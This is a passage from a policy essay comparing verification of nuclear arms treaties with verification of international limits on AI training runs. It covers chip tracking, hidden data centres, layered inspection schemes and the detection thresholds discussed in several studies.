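The type rule in SALT II worked because a missile needed flight tests, and radars could detect them. A developer tests a model inside the data centre where it was trained, and nobody outside can tell that a test has taken place. An AI agreement could require developers to report their tests, but it could not rely on a visible event to trigger the rule.

Copying is a bigger problem. When a country blew up an SS-18 silo, replacing it meant months of digging in view of satellites. Deleting a model proves very little, because a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B fits on an ordinary hard drive. The nuclear treaties could also tolerate a few hidden missiles, whereas one successful secret training run can produce as many copies as its owner has chips to run. MIRI's draft says that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once." No arms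 control treaty has met that standard or tried to meet it. The copies still need chips to run, which is a reason to count chips even after a dangerous model exists.

Software changes can also make a model more capable without any visible event. A bomber had to go into a workshop to be fitted with cruise missiles, but a developer can improve a model overnight on the chips it already has. The illustrative rules can count the computation this uses if the site's meters work, but they can't detect a better algorithm that gets more out of the same computation.

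Private companies own most of the relevant chips, while governments owned the missiles. Baker's 2023 study of the nuclear record still lists the regulation of companies as a similarity with AI, since international safeguards cover many private nuclear energy firms. Even the superpower treaties covered some private property. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that a company, Hercules, owned the Utah plant where Soviet inspectors lived.

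Hercules made rocket motors for the US government, which knew what it had ordered, but a cloud company may rent chips to thousands of customers, and neither it nor its government may know what they are all doing. If inspectors found a forbidden run, they would have to decide whether to blame the customer, the company or the state. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government with good channels for reporting could be expected to report such a run itself, so its silence would suggest that it was involved. That inference seems fair only if the government has the legal power to check what customers are running.

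The chips also have far more peaceful uses than missiles do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They also raise the difficulty of hiring, since international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

Some differences make AI easier to verify. Baker notes that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, whereas many countries have uranium and the means to process it. But enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can find at some distance, and a training run leaves no such trace.

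### Does the nuclear record justify optimism?

Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of using chips to verify rules on large training runs would be no worse than ones states had already managed. For each difficulty, he looked for a nuclear agreement that had worked despite a similar one.

The clearest precedent concerns secrecy, since nearly every country has told international inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. One estimate is that inspecting the data centres used for the largest training runs would cost less than, or very roughly the same as, what states accept for nuclear safeguards. Laws and precedents could develop gradually, since all of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

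The argument depends on two preparations that Baker calls "tall orders". Researchers must develop secure and affordable ways to check how chips are used without exposing secrets, and governments must set up an early, incomplete system that they can quickly strengthen. The first includes much of what makes AI hard to verify. The argument also has a gap, because different treaties overcame these difficulties at different times, and an AI agreement might have to overcome them all at once.

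Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification system of each kind. But he also points out that neither superpower seems to have tried to keep far more weapons than a treaty allowed, so this record doesn't show whether the systems would have detected cheating on that scale.

Baker and colleagues have since described in more detail what a verification system for AI might look like. It would have six layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement without the others, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

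If each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, the chance of a violation escaping all six would be 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent. But Baker and colleagues say that the three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. With only the three layers that rely on people, the chance of escape rises to 12.5 per cent. The true figure is probably higher because these layers are not independent. A government that can scare engineers out of reporting a violation can also tell them what to say in an interview.

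Their framework also shows why more layers of verification may not help. A verifier has to establish four things: that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that there were no undeclared ones. A sensible cheat will exploit whichever check is easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 40 per cent at hidden ones, the whole system is about 40 per cent effective.

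Two analyses that Uppsala University published in 2026 look at the wider treaty record. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 agreements. In treaties between two parties, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors also made eight to nine times as much use of remote monitoring. From this they propose a new international organisation for AI. It would continuously monitor indicators such as power use and chip exports, send inspectors to investigate anomalies and visit major sites, and launch some challenge inspections automatically so that no government would have to accuse another.

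In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification intensity of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, since the superpowers had similar reasons and means to demand strict checks from each other.

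The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the ranking is a problem for the proposed organisation. Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements among many countries get weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous, and that deep access to AI systems would be harder to justify than access to missiles. A treaty between the United States and China might come closer to the conditions that produced START, but it would not cover chips held by other countries.

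The most specific sceptical argument is that finding chips a country has already hidden becomes intractable as the computation needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make this argument in *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals for AI agreements and asks at what facility size each kind of measure would stop working. They are fairly optimistic about sites that inspectors already know, because in the worst case inspectors can have the power cut. They also think that states can track new chips, since one company makes almost all of the advanced logic and only three make the high-bandwidth memory.

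Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The imaginary site, with ten times as many chips, would be easy to spot. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, at the edge of what satellites can find, would take about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak, but only three days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against a low limit but a much weaker one against a high limit, at least until better methods make the high limit irrelevant.

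Many such sites could exist without appearing in public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch was looking only for large facilities and had no spies, so governments could presumably do much better. If governments also controlled the supply of new chips, they would mainly need to get the count right once, when the agreement began. That starting count was also the weak point in START's accounts of mobile missiles.

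The nuclear precedent is discouraging. According to Baker, the original international safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. Other states discovered this in 1991, but the model agreement that gave inspectors stronger powers followed only in 1997. If AI training methods became only three times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 700 over a similar six-year delay.
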